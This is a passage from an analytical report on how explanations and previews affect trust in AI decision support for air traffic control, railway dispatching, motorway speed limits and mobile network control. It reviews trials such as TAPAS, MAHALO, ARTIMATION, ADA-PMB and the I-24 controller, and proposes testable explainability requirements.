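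Although the tool ranked several clearances, controllers wanted to see a single solution by default, with the option to search for more. This is probably because they often had very little time between learning of a conflict and having to solve it. Most also said that more information would not necessarily have improved on what their own experience told them. TenneT's grid operators use a table of 20 to 30 strategies, but they are planning for the next day.

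The position of the display mattered too. The tool first ran on a second screen. When the team moved it onto the radar screen, controllers found it very useful because they did not have to look away from the traffic. They had little use for a separate map of the conflict, since the radar already showed it.

Controllers who disagreed with a clearance still tended to accept it if it solved the conflict. That is sensible if the solution is just different from theirs, but less so if the clearance creates a new problem ten minutes later. The trial did not measure how often controllers would have noticed such a problem.

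In some level 3 runs, the researchers made the tool malfunction. The controllers detected the failure every time, took over and solved the remaining conflicts. Valle and colleagues had expected this of well-trained controllers, but they do not report how long the takeovers took, so the result does not show how much warning a controller would need in busier traffic.

### Delays assigned the day before

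The other TAPAS trial came several months earlier, and its lessons influenced the design of the conflict tool. It concerned flow management, which prevents too many aircraft from entering a sector at once. Flow managers in the trial worked on the day before the flights, so they had more than minutes to decide. They looked for "hotspots", where expected traffic exceeded 110 per cent of a sector's capacity, and removed them by delaying flights on the ground or limiting their altitude.

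The AI system treated every flight as an agent that could choose its own delay. It simulated a whole day in ten-minute steps. At each step, a flight could add up to ten minutes to its delay until it reached a fixed maximum. Each agent's choice depended on demand in all the sectors on its route, so one solution could relieve several hotspots at once, whereas flow managers normally deal with one sector at a time.

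To explain the results, the team trained a surrogate decision tree to imitate the reinforcement-learning system. For any flight and step, the tree showed the reasons for the chosen delay and those that favoured another choice. A second screen let users compare solutions and see how each one had developed.

Users considered the explanations appropriate, although they sometimes found them hard to get to. They found the detail about each step of the algorithm's calculation excessive. They said they would not consult it during operations but that it would probably help in training and certification. Lack of time cannot be the only reason, because they were planning for the following day.

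They also wanted to see effects by sector instead of by flight, along with totals such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected. A summary such as "Sector North falls from 118 to 99 per cent of capacity, with 14 flights delayed" (invented figures) shows a flow manager whether her sector will be within its limit tomorrow, which an explanation of one flight's 20-minute delay does not. The sector view was especially important at level 2, where users had to accept or reject a solution as a whole even though it might affect several sectors. They still wanted to be able to trace the totals to individual flights.

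The users did not reject the system's unfamiliar approach, but they wanted a guarantee that it was fair and did not favour any airline or country. An explanation of one delay cannot provide that guarantee, so the company would have to compare delays across airlines over many days.

The European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol already uses an algorithm called CASA to assign delays when flow managers restrict traffic. The people who depend on CASA cannot see how it works, but they trust it because it solves the imbalances. They thought level 3 was feasible for flow management on similar terms, because if the new system proved effective, they would come to trust it through use and would not need many explanations.

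Flow managers trust CASA without explanations, but a new AI system would lack its track record. They know CASA from long use, while a learning system may behave differently each time its developers retrain it. Flow managers also have time to correct a poor delay plan made the day before, but a controller may not have time to correct a poor clearance.

The trial also put manual work at a disadvantage. CASA was not available at level 1, so users had to calculate delays by hand. Level 1 was meant to represent current practice but involved less automation, so any comparison with the higher levels would overstate the AI's benefits.

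### Whether reliability matters more than explanations

Valle and colleagues conclude that users need trust in the system more than they need explanations, and that this trust comes from seeing the system perform well. They add that seeing the effect of a solution before deciding seems more valuable than an explanation. They warn that one bad failure can quickly destroy trust that took a long time to build.

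SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic research that funded the project, described its results differently. After the flow-management trial, it announced that the feedback had helped to confirm that explainability was a key element in building trust. It also states on its *TAPAS* page that an air traffic controller needs a deeper understanding of an AI system's solutions than an operator whose work is not safety-critical. In the trials, however, the controllers who handled conflicts asked for less explanation than their colleagues in flow management.

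Part of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. The controllers wanted to know what the tool had detected and what would happen if they followed its advice, but had little interest in how the model had arrived at that advice. Controllers may also need a deeper understanding, but in training, where TAPAS users appreciated explanations until they understood the system's approach.

The trials cannot establish that reliability matters more than explanation, because no group used the conflict tool with an explanation of its model and nobody compared a reliable version with an unreliable one. The conclusion is based on questionnaires, debriefings and notes researchers took while watching people work. Valle and colleagues recommend further research with more extensive measures of human performance.

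They also do not state how many people took part. CORDIS reports that the testers included controllers, trainers and industry representatives, so some of the opinions may have come from people who do not control traffic every day. Those who do are likely to need explanations less, since they can often work out why a clearance makes sense. A recently qualified controller might need more help.

Previews also miss whatever the tool misses, as in the grid example with the faulty meter. The conflict tool projected an aircraft's path from its flight plan or, if it had deviated, from its current course, so it could not predict that a pilot would turn to avoid a storm. A note such as "Assumes 742 stays on its present heading" would warn the controller without explaining the model.

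The controllers' main worry about level 3 was that they would gradually lose their skills if they only monitored the system, and would then be unable to take over in a difficult situation. They wanted the system to report its own malfunctions, and they wanted enough training to regain control. The malfunction runs do not show whether this skill loss would happen, because the participants still controlled traffic for a living and the trial lasted three days, whereas skills fade over months or years. Better explanations would not solve the problem, since a controller who understands why the system failed still needs the skill to separate the aircraft herself.

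### Advice that matches the controller's own style

Another way to make advice acceptable is to propose what the controller would have done anyway. In an experiment for the MAHALO project, Westin, Borst and colleagues compared this approach with transparency (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). They could analyse data from 32 of the 34 controllers who took part. The 18 in Italy had an average of about 21 years' experience, and the 14 in Sweden about 17.

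Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts without help. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an AI agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a change of heading for each conflict. The advice came in three versions:

- **personal** advice imitated the controller's own earlier solutions;
- **group** advice imitated the controllers as a group;
- **optimised** advice ignored their preferences, and aimed to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from the route as possible.

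The display had three levels of transparency. The lowest showed only a line for the new heading. The middle one added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict, and the highest added a short text explaining the solution and stating how far apart the aircraft would pass. Controllers saw all nine combinations in two traffic situations, A and B. They could accept the advice or change it, and those in Sweden could also reject it.

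More transparency had no overall effect on any measure. Matching the controller's style had an inconsistent effect, as shown by the controllers' ratings of how much they agreed with the advice.

| Site and situation | Which advice controllers agreed with | How much they changed the planned distance between aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised more than personal or group | Optimised 0.54 miles, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
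| Italy, B | No overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised more than group | Personal 0.70 miles, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group more than optimised | Most for optimised |

The effects on speed and workload were weaker still. Controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice in one of the four cases, Sweden A. Workload varied with the type of advice only in Italy B, where no two types differed significantly.

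Some of the confusion comes from the labels "personal" and "optimised". Six solutions to each type of conflict were too few to train a stable model of one person, so the researchers constructed the personal advice by hand from patterns in each controller's solutions. Most controllers were not very consistent in which aircraft they turned, in which direction, or how far apart they kept the two. In Italy A, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the supposedly personal advice, so the Italy A result does not show that controllers prefer unfamiliar advice.

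The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it usually kept aircraft 6 to 8 miles apart and came about 20 seconds into the exercise. In Sweden it aimed for more than 10 miles and came after about 90 seconds. Many controllers probably regarded 10 miles of separation as wasteful.

To examine this, Westin and colleagues split the controllers at each site into halves by how close their usual separation was to that of the optimised advice. Those with similar preferences generally responded better. In Italy B, with the most transparent display, they typically left the planned distance unchanged, while the other half changed it by 2.57 miles. If the researchers tested all seven measures in every situation and at every level of transparency, they made 84 comparisons, and chance would produce about four significant results. They found 11, with 10 of them favouring the controllers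 with similar preferences. This is suggestive, but the groups were small.

Transparency may not have increased acceptance because a display that states the planned distance lets a controller see at once whether she agrees with it. If she doesn't, she has a reason to change the advice. Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should help people decide whether advice is suitable, which will sometimes make them accept it less. A supplier who measures success by acceptance would count this as a failure, even when the explanation had helped the controller decide.

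An earlier project, MUFASA, matched advice exactly to the individual styles of 16 controllers by disguising recordings of their own solutions as computer advice. The controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice and responded to it faster, but they sometimes rejected it. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn investigated why controllers rejected their own solutions when they believed these came from a machine.

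Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, draw a bolder conclusion from MAHALO. They see the greatest benefit in advice that closely matches the controller's own way of working and explains little, because transparency is unnecessary as long as the system does the right thing. The mixed results only weakly support this. Controllers also have to be able to tell when the system is doing the wrong thing, which is hard. Advice that copies a controller's habits gives her no second opinion and may repeat her mistakes. Cocchioni and colleagues recognise that imitation could make the whole system less efficient, and recommend checking personalised advice against performance targets.

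### Plain advice compared with two kinds of explanation

The ARTIMATION project gave people the same advice but varied how much of its background they saw. Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested this approach with 11 experts and 10 students at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse (*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*). The experts were mostly instructors, with some former controllers, and the students had almost finished their training.

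A genetic algorithm produced the advice. It generates many sets of flight paths, keeps mainly the best ones, and changes and combines them repeatedly. It favours solutions with short conflicts, short routes and few instructions to pilots. Participants saw its final proposal in one of three forms:

- The **"black box"** showed the proposed paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
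- The **heat map** added the other paths the algorithm had tried, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red.
- The **storyboard** showed the solution step by step, an alternative, and the last solution that would still work if the controller waited.

For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then studied the advice for up to a minute. They drew the solution they would choose and answered questions about the display.

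| Display | Experts' rating of their understanding (out of 5) | Students' rating | Experts who preferred it | Students who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 4.0 | 4.4 | 11 of 11 | 6 of 10 |
| Heat map | 3.5 | 4.1 | 0 | 3 of 10 |
| Storyboard | 3.2 | 3.7 | 0 | 1 of 10 |

The experts preferred the black box because it was straightforward and let them decide faster. They worried that the heat map would hide important information on the radar and that the storyboard would take up too much of their attention. Some students liked the heat map because they could use it to find their own solution. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

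This result is less surprising than the name "black box" suggests, because the display showed where every aircraft would go and how close they would come to each other. TAPAS controllers asked for much the same information. ARTIMATION therefore compared a preview with a preview plus an explanation, and did not test advice alone.

Experts were also more reluctant than students to accept advice that differed from their own solution. One said he might be unable to recover quickly if a plan he had not made went wrong. Students more often began to doubt their own solutions, which could be dangerous when the algorithm is wrong, though useful when it is right. Most participants saw no use for the tool in conflicts between two aircraft but thought the black box could help with three or more. They considered the explanations less suitable for such complex cases, where they would take longest to read.

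Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out of time-pressured work and using them for training and for reviewing events afterwards. The controllers' comments support this, but the experiment provides no strong evidence about performance. The paper reports ratings, interviews and brain recordings, but not how safe or efficient the participants' drawn solutions were. Experts may also have favoured the black box because it resembled the tools they already used.

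In a later paper, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) compare the heat map with the black box, apparently in the same group that Hurter and colleagues studied, since the school, numbers and ages match. They conclude that the heat map reduced mental workload, as measured from brain activity, and made people more willing to use the tool. Hurter and colleagues asked the same two questions, about liking the tool and wanting to use it, and found the black box significantly more acceptable. If both papers used the same answers, their conclusions about acceptance cannot both be right. Until this is resolved, a supplier should not cite either as proof that controllers welcome or reject heat maps.

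Neither MAHALO nor ARTIMATION deliberately included bad advice, so they cannot show whether matching or transparency helps controllers avoid errors. There is moderately good evidence that matching increases acceptance, but only weak evidence that added transparency does. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) combines the lessons of both projects and recommends transparency for tasks that are not time-critical and for when the system and the controller disagree.

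Those two recommendations conflict when a disagreement arises with three minutes left. The best compromise would probably be a short comparison, such as "Your turn: 4.2 miles apart. Proposed turn: 7.0 miles." The tool can calculate both distances without explaining its model, but it needs the controller's intended turn as input. She could enter her clearance before issuing it, if that takes no longer than giving it to the pilot.

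### Newer projects and the step to live traffic

Researchers have since applied these ideas to other aviation jobs. HAIKU, a European project, used the joint guidelines to design a digital assistant for people who coordinate air taxis and similar aircraft over cities. TRUSTY, the successor to ARTIMATION, concerns remote digital towers, from which controllers direct traffic at an airport they see only on screens. AI4REALNET's air traffic work includes dividing airspace into sectors.

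JARVIS, another European project, is closer to the original problem. According to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*, ENAC and Airbus Defence and Space tested a digital assistant that helps controllers resolve conflicts as new kinds of aircraft enter the airspace. They used a dedicated test room with a radar display, so this was also a simulation.

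Britain's Project Bluebird focuses first on whether the AI is competent. The air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter are developing agents that control traffic in a digital copy of British airspace. The adapted trainee exam by Carvell and colleagues is part of this project and addresses reliability, which TAPAS users put first. Passing the exam would not show that a controller could safely take over from an agent halfway through resolving a conflict, when some aircraft have yet to return to their routes.

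The evidence from TAPAS, MAHALO and ARTIMATION comes entirely from simulations. TAPAS was at a particularly early stage. According to CORDIS, it fully reached only the first of nine levels of technology readiness, and part of the second. The ninth level means proven in operation. CASA, which assigns delays without explaining them, is the only automated adviser in these studies with a long record in daily service.

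## Explanations in railway and road traffic control

In air traffic control, bad advice can bring two aircraft too close together. On a railway, signalling equipment normally keeps trains apart whatever the dispatcher decides, so a bad decision mostly causes delay, and most of that delay may fall on trains far from the original problem. An explanation that covers only the train that was first delayed can therefore leave out the best reason to reject a plan. In road traffic control, an AI system may change speed limits far too often for staff to approve each change.

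### What a dispatcher decides after a delay

Suppose an express is running ten minutes late. The dispatcher may have to decide on:

- **order:** whether it passes the next junction before or after a slower train;
- **route:** whether it stays on its usual line or takes another;
- **platform:** where it stops if another train now occupies its platform;
- **connection:** whether another train waits for its passengers.

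In Germany, the dispatcher also has to pass her decision on to signal setters. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) explains that dispatchers watch long stretches of track and coordinate the signal setters, who each handle safety-related operations in a small area. They usually communicate by telephone, so every change of plan requires a call.

### Tools at Swiss Federal Railways and Deutsche Bahn

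Railways use conventional optimisation in daily work, while reinforcement learning for dispatching is still mostly confined to simulations.

| Tool or project | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rail Control System, Swiss Federal Railways | Live monitoring and routing options; systems of this type rely heavily on conventional optimisation | In service |
| ADA-PMB, Deutsche Bahn | Conventional optimisation, with machine learning to speed it up | Pilot in six areas |
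| Deutsche Bahn's regional train company | Reinforcement learning | Tests based on a traffic simulation |
| Flatland projects | Reinforcement learning with many agents | Simulation only |

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe the Swiss system only briefly. Much more is public about ADA-PMB, an assistant from DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn company that runs the tracks. Its pilot areas handle between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day. It works as follows:

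1. It takes a snapshot of the tracks, the timetable, the trains' positions and the routes already set.
2. It works out the possible routes and speeds for each train.
3. It prepares hints, which are guesses at parts of a good plan. Some come from the previous run. For trains whose old plan no longer fits, a machine-learning model predicts the speeds.
4. A commercial solver has 60 seconds to look for the plan with the least delay at passenger stops, taking the trains' priorities into account.
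5. The tool uses the plan only if the solver can prove that it is within 10 per cent of the best possible one.
6. It compares the plan with the latest situation and turns it into recommendations.

The solver can ignore the hints, so a bad prediction wastes time but does not dictate the plan.

DB InfraGO decided not to let machine learning choose the plans. According to Zieger and Richta, it is hard to explain why a learned model found a particular solution, or to prove that the solution is the best one. This is a problem because the company must not discriminate between the train companies that use its tracks. With optimisation, it can show that a plan came from stated priorities and is close to the best result.

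This kind of proof helps the company justify itself to train companies, but it does little for the dispatcher, who sees the trains involved, the location and the time left to act, but not the reason for the choice. Zieger and Richta call the solver a black box. Conventional optimisation therefore still needs explanations, but some are easier to produce because engineers can add a constraint such as "the freight train goes first" and run the solver again.

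The recommendations appear in a separate window. The dispatcher reads one, finds the same trains on her main display, judges the proposal and telephones the signal setter. Zieger and Richta report that because of these steps some recommendations are never carried out, especially when many conflicts occur at once, which is when the tool should help most. In the planned version, she would click on a warning symbol at the station concerned, see the proposal and its effects, and accept or reject it. The signal setter would then get the same choice on his own screen, and they would need to talk only if they disagreed. This would probably save her more time than rewording the recommendation could.

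Learned systems may eventually offer better plans in severe disruptions. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Train Timetable Rescheduling with Graph Representation* (2024) reports that a learned method did better than a leading commercial solver in complex cases when both had limited time. But the paper leaves out cancelling trains and breaking connections, which it calls infrequent but crucial decisions. ADA-PMB's recommendations cover the order of trains and changes of track or line, so the dispatcher may also have to decide about connections without its help.

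### Following the knock-on effects

In this invented example, an express is stuck behind regional train 21 as both approach Alder, a station with two tracks. Beyond Alder the line is single-track as far as Birch, and freight train 90 is coming the other way. A tool proposes three steps.

| Step | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1. Train 21 waits at Alder while the express overtakes it | Express saves 12 minutes, train 21 loses 4 |
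| 2. Freight 90 waits at Birch instead of Alder | Freight 90 loses 5 minutes |
| 3. Train 33 waits at Cedar, further along, for passengers from train 21 | Train 33 loses 3 minutes |

If the dispatcher accepts step 1 but refuses step 2, the freight train enters the single track while the other trains occupy both tracks at Alder. The signals prevent a collision, but none of the three trains can continue. An explanation of step 1 that mentioned only the express and train 21 would be accurate but still lead her to cause this deadlock.

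She can refuse step 3 by itself, and whether she should depends on how the railway measures delay. Steps 1 and 2 reduce total train delay by 3 minutes, but holding train 33 adds 3 minutes back. Suppose 40 people are changing trains at Cedar and the next train leaves half an hour later. Holding train 33 would save them a total of 20 hours of waiting and delay its 200 passengers by a total of 10 hours. A tool that counts passengers' time would therefore hold the train, but one that adds up train delays would show no benefit from holding it.

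The dispatcher could see all of this in a few lines:

For example, a system might advise a railway traffic controller to let an express overtake train 21 at Alder and to keep freight 90 at Birch. The controller would have to accept both changes or neither. The express would save 12 minutes, while train 21 would lose 4 and freight 90 would lose 5. The controller could decide separately whether to hold train 33 at Cedar for 40 passengers, which would delay that train by 3 minutes.

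A plan can also be incomplete because the software covers only part of a route or period. *Railway Operation Rescheduling System via Dynamic Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that such a schedule is impractical because staff then have to reschedule the rest by hand and join the pieces together, which is unfamiliar work.

DB InfraGO cannot optimise the whole network at once because the calculation grows too quickly, so it divides the network into areas and often plans only 20 minutes ahead. In an example from Zieger and Richta, the tool lets a fast train overtake a slow one in one area. If the neighbouring area's calculation doesn't include this change, it uses the old order and makes an oncoming train wait much longer than necessary. The areas can exchange their results, but they calculate at different times, so the plans may take several runs to settle. Until then, a display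 should mark delays beyond the boundary as provisional.

ADA-PMB leaves out some knock-on effects because it does not check whether two journeys need the same vehicle or crew, which Zieger and Richta attribute partly to missing data. A four-minute delay may therefore look harmless even if it makes the driver late for her next train. "Crew and vehicle changes not checked" would be a useful line on the screen.

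Another approach lets people build a plan step by step. *Guided Exploration of Iterative Schedule Modifications* (2026) presents a tool for planning the use of traction units, the vehicles that power trains. It simulates each possible change to the current schedule, ranks the changes by their effect, and gives more detail before the planner commits to one. It looks only one step ahead, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. That suits planners, who have time to explore. In the Alder example, a one-step preview would make the overtaking look like a bad choice, because it works only together with the change at Birch.

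### Evidence from dispatchers

A brief search found no trials in which train dispatchers used recommendations with explanations, although some may exist. The closest evidence comes from the ADA-PMB pilot, where dispatchers can anonymously rate each recommendation thumbs up or down. Zieger and Richta report a lot of positive feedback and some useful criticism, but give no figures. A thumbs down is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the plan was bad, it came too late or nobody had time to make the call.

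Deutsche Bahn could get better evidence fairly easily. It intends to move ADA-PMB into its new control system, PRISMA, in stages, so for a while it could compare areas that have the integrated display with areas that still have the separate window. Easier communication could also explain any difference, so to isolate the effect of the information about effects, some dispatchers would need the new display without it.

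### How the railway industry uses explainability

In their paper on trust in railway AI, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who all work for Alstom, present explainability mostly as a tool for engineers to see what a model has focused on, find faults and validate results. Their examples of local explanations in production concern models that recognise trackside signals or classify wheel damage. They propose a process in which engineers study the model's general behaviour during training and its individual predictions in service, with no separate role for dispatchers.

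The paper mentions incident investigation in only one sentence, which calls root cause analysis a new use for explainability but gives no example. The idea is reasonable but limited. If a wheel-inspection model missed a crack, a map of the pixels behind its decision might show that it had relied on a patch of dirt. That would explain the model's mistake, but not why the wheel cracked or why nobody noticed.

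Investigating a dispatching tool would be harder. With a 60-second limit, a solver may find a different plan on a faster computer or with different hints, so an investigator who reruns the calculation could explain a plan that the dispatcher never saw. The record for investigators must therefore include the solver's hints and the snapshot as well as the plan.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues point out that researchers have concentrated on explaining models that work with images, while railways depend heavily on tables and measurements over time. Like Cynthia Rudin, they prefer models that people can read directly, which they consider the only safe way for now to guarantee a trustworthy explanation. Requiring such models is sensible for safety equipment, such as the interlocking that prevents conflicting routes, but probably too strict for dispatching, because a dispatcher can often judge a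 plan by its effects without following the solver.

They also recommend defining the conditions a system is meant for, known as its operational design domain, and detecting when it is operating outside them. A warning to a dispatcher might read, "This timetable is unlike any in the training data."

### Signals, incidents and speed limits on the road

The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) describes an AI system on Interstate 24, between Nashville and Murfreesboro, that supports several traffic tasks with different amounts of human control. The system sets variable speed limits itself. For lane closures, it uses information that technicians enter. It only recommends changes to traffic signal timing, which help nearby roads absorb traffic leaving the motorway after a major crash.

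The signal recommendations are closest to the advice a train dispatcher receives. A technician needs to know which crash prompted the change, how long it should last and on which side streets drivers will wait longer. The system makes a recommendation within seconds, whereas the traffic simulations that older tools use take minutes. This gives the technician more time to decide but less help in judging the recommendation, because those simulations also compare possible responses. The Tennessee Department of Transportation lists comparing the performance of response plans among the functions its system does not yet have.

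The use of a variable speed limit controller to detect incidents was partly unplanned. In *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the controller reacted to unusual congestion less than a minute after it began, on average. Reports reached the traffic centre's database more than nine minutes after the start. Some staff therefore began to treat a reduced limit at an odd time or place as an alarm and to check it with the nearest camera, although they had no explanation of the controller's model.

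### The Interstate 24 speed-limit controller

The learned controller has run since 8 March 2024 on a 17-mile stretch with 67 overhead gantries, about half a mile apart in each direction. Every 30 seconds it chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour for each gantry. That is 134 decisions a minute, so staff can supervise only the exceptions.

The software chooses each gantry's speed limit from five numbers: the traffic speed and occupancy (how much of the time vehicles cover the sensor) at that gantry and at the next one upstream, and the limit it has just chosen for the next gantry downstream (further along in the direction of travel). It starts at the downstream end and works backwards, so that drivers meet gradually lower limits before they reach a queue. Its developers trained it in a traffic simulator, with rewards for warning of congestion, slowing traffic smoothly and keeping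 limits high when the road is clear.

Four rules restrict what the gantries can display.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Limits may fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next | 70, 60, 50 is allowed; 70, 50, 30 is not |
| Limits must stay reasonably close to actual speeds | If the model chooses 70 in dense traffic moving at 43, the sign shows 50 |
| No limit may exceed the maximum for that part of the road | A choice of 70 becomes 55 where 55 is the maximum |
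| A single gantry may not show a higher limit than both its neighbours | 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50 |

The rule about actual speeds exists partly because the traffic centre wanted limits that it could easily explain to motorists, even though this ruled out some unusual ways of smoothing traffic. Restricting a system to behaviour that people can explain is an alternative to explaining whatever it does, but it may reduce performance.

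The speed limit on one gantry also affects the limits on others. If four gantries in a row show 60, 50, 40 and 30 mph, the 60 limit is a response to a queue at least a mile and a half ahead. Feature attribution for the first gantry might correctly name "the next gantry's limit" as the main factor, but that would not help an operator find the queue. A useful explanation would trace the limits to the first sensor recording slow traffic: "60 here because traffic is at 22 mph near mile 58."

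#### What staff can see and override

Staff can watch the road and the posted limits, and they enter incidents into the traffic centre's software, which checks each proposed limit against the rules before posting it. Staff can also set a lower maximum for events such as roadworks. Zhang and colleagues describe no other manual override of the limits, and no display that gives the controller's reasons. Lowering the maximum would not help if a faulty sensor produced a limit of 30 on an empty road. For future work, the researchers suggest distilling the controller into a simpler form whose logic people can understand.

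#### Results

The widely quoted figure of 98 per cent is the share of decisions that the safety rules left unchanged at westbound gantries with the normal maximum of 70. *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, an announcement on the research site CPS-VO, misleadingly calls it "98% effectiveness". In peak hours, when the limits matter most, the share at such gantries was 93 per cent westbound and 86.5 per cent eastbound. None of these figures measures whether the limits were right.

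The warnings are better evidence. When traffic ahead fell below 30 mph, the previous gantry should already have shown 30. On 15 weekday mornings, the learned controller did this 88.6 per cent of the time, compared with 74.4 per cent for the older rule-based method, which ran in the background without controlling any signs. Both gave false warnings less than 2 per cent of the time. The learned controller's success rate was 98 per cent when measured with its own roadside sensors, but 88.6 per cent when measured with detailed camera data. Assessors should therefore not rely on the data a system uses to make its decisions.

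The effect on crashes is much less certain.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| When the limits were reduced, or would have been | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| **Total** | **42.0** | **42.3** |

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) gives the 14 per cent fall in the first row as its headline figure. The total hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6 per cent. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier crash, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. The abstract by Zhang and colleagues gives a 26 per cent reduction in the crash rate. That figure does not appear in their results and may come from adding the 14 per cent fall to the 12 per cent rise at other times.

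The whole improvement also cannot be credited to the learned controller, because the "year after" began in June 2023 and the rule-based method controlled the signs until March 2024. Variable limits can reduce crashes without reinforcement learning. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a Belgian study that found 18 per cent fewer injury crashes after a conventional system came into use.

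### Turning a general wish into a testable requirement

The requirement "The system shall be explainable" is impossible to test. Leue and colleagues divide it into nine requirements. The system must be able to produce explanations. These must be understandable in both presentation and content, correct, and "good", meaning correct and measurably helpful. Their timing and scope should be adaptable. To derive explanations, the system also needs models of the people, the situation and itself.

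They try out the list on a traffic management system at a city junction, with two imagined users. Alice is a passenger in a self-driving car, and the system tells her about roadworks and a faster route before she notices the problem. Bob drives an emergency vehicle and asks how to cross the junction quickly and safely. The system sends a route to his navigation screen, with live pictures of the junction so he can check it. A single fixed message would not suit both users, because the cases differ in who starts the conversation, how much time there is and what the person has to verify.

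The case study shows how to identify what a requirement must cover, but it is weak evidence that the resulting list is complete, because the researchers invented both cases. It includes no control-room staff, time limits or pass marks, so a buyer has to add all three.

| General requirement | What a buyer has to add |
|---|---|
| Understandable | A question with a right answer, and a pass mark |
| Correct | Something to check it against, such as a simulator or another sensor |
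| Well timed | A number of seconds |
| Right scope | The decision it covers, and how far to follow the effects |

Leue and colleagues want explanations to follow from "provably correct" models, but accept that a model of the surroundings can never be completely correct. For a railway or a motorway, a measured error rate is more realistic than proof of correctness. The figures in the following requirements are examples, and each company should adjust them to the time its operators have to decide.

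**Rail**

When the tool recommends changing the order of trains, it must show the three trains that lose the most time, any missed connection, and the steps that the dispatcher must accept together. The full explanation must appear within 2 seconds of the recommendation. In the test, twenty dispatchers each handle ten simulated disruptions at peak workload. The tool passes if, in at least 180 of the 200 cases, the dispatcher correctly states within 30 seconds of the recommendation which train loses the most time and whether a given step can be refused by itself.

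A display with a true success rate of exactly 90 per cent would fail this test nearly half the time by chance, so the supplier should aim for a higher rate. The test measures only comprehension, so the company still needs a simulator trial with flawed plans.

**Road**

When the controller posts a limit of 40 mph or less at an unusual time or place, the display must explain it within 10 seconds. The explanation must include the first sensor downstream that detects slow traffic, that sensor's reading and the reading's age, a reading from a neighbouring sensor, and any safety rule that changed the limit. To test the display, ten technicians each judge 20 replayed events, 12 with real slow traffic and 8 with a faulty sensor. The display passes if they correctly identify at least 108 of the 120 real slowdowns and 72 of the 80 faults, each within 60 seconds.

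The separate pass marks prevent technicians from passing by treating every event as real. At least half of the events should have no working camera, because a clear picture of the road would show technicians the answer however good or bad the explanation was.

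## Explanations in telecommunications networks

The software in a mobile network makes far more decisions than the motorway controller on Interstate 24, many of them too fast for a person to notice. Engineers in the network operations centre, the control room of a telecommunications company, set goals and limits for the software, watch for alarms and intervene when the automation makes things worse. They rarely need an explanation of a single fast decision. More often they want to know how the software usually behaves, why it missed a goal, or which of several programs caused an alarm.

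### Three control loops

The radio access network connects phones to the rest of a mobile network through base stations and their antennas. Each base station serves one or more areas called cells. In an *open* radio access network, equipment and software from different suppliers work together through interfaces specified by the O-RAN Alliance, an industry body. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of control software that operate at different speeds.

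| Time for each decision | Software | Typical job | What an engineer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 milliseconds | dApps, a proposed extension | Allocating radio capacity to phones | Set limits beforehand |
| 10 milliseconds to 1 second | xApps | Adjusting power or dividing capacity between services | Set policies, and investigate afterwards |
| Above 1 second | rApps | Deciding when to save energy, and setting policies for xApps | Approve, change or stop an action, if there is time |

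The slowest loop has no upper limit, so it includes decisions that take minutes. Four tasks in this loop and in the operations centre can leave an engineer time to read an explanation:

- **Energy saving.** An rApp can set the policy for switching radio equipment off and on, and leave an xApp to carry it out.
- **Antenna tilt.** Pointing an antenna further up extends its reach, while pointing it down concentrates the signal and reduces interference with other cells. Ericsson's *Reinforcement learning* notes that settings like this also affect people in the surrounding cells. The company, which makes network equipment, says it validated learned tilt control in the live network of the Spanish company MásMóvil.
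- **Fault diagnosis.** After an alarm, an engineer has to find out which equipment or software caused it.
- **Service guarantees.** A network company can sell a customer a *slice*, a share of the network with a guaranteed speed or delay, and may owe a penalty if it breaks the guarantee. Software can predict a breach and try to prevent it.

### Explanations that take milliseconds

Researchers have put much effort into producing explanations quickly enough for the faster loops. In *XAI-on-RAN*, Basaran and Dressler (2025) used a radio testbed in which a model predicted the data rate of a phone mounted on a mobile robot. Each prediction took about 5 milliseconds. Reading the model's attention weights, which indicate the moments it weighted most heavily, added 0.6 milliseconds. Combining them with Integrated Gradients added 2.8 milliseconds, and a Shapley-value method, timed offline, added about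 15.

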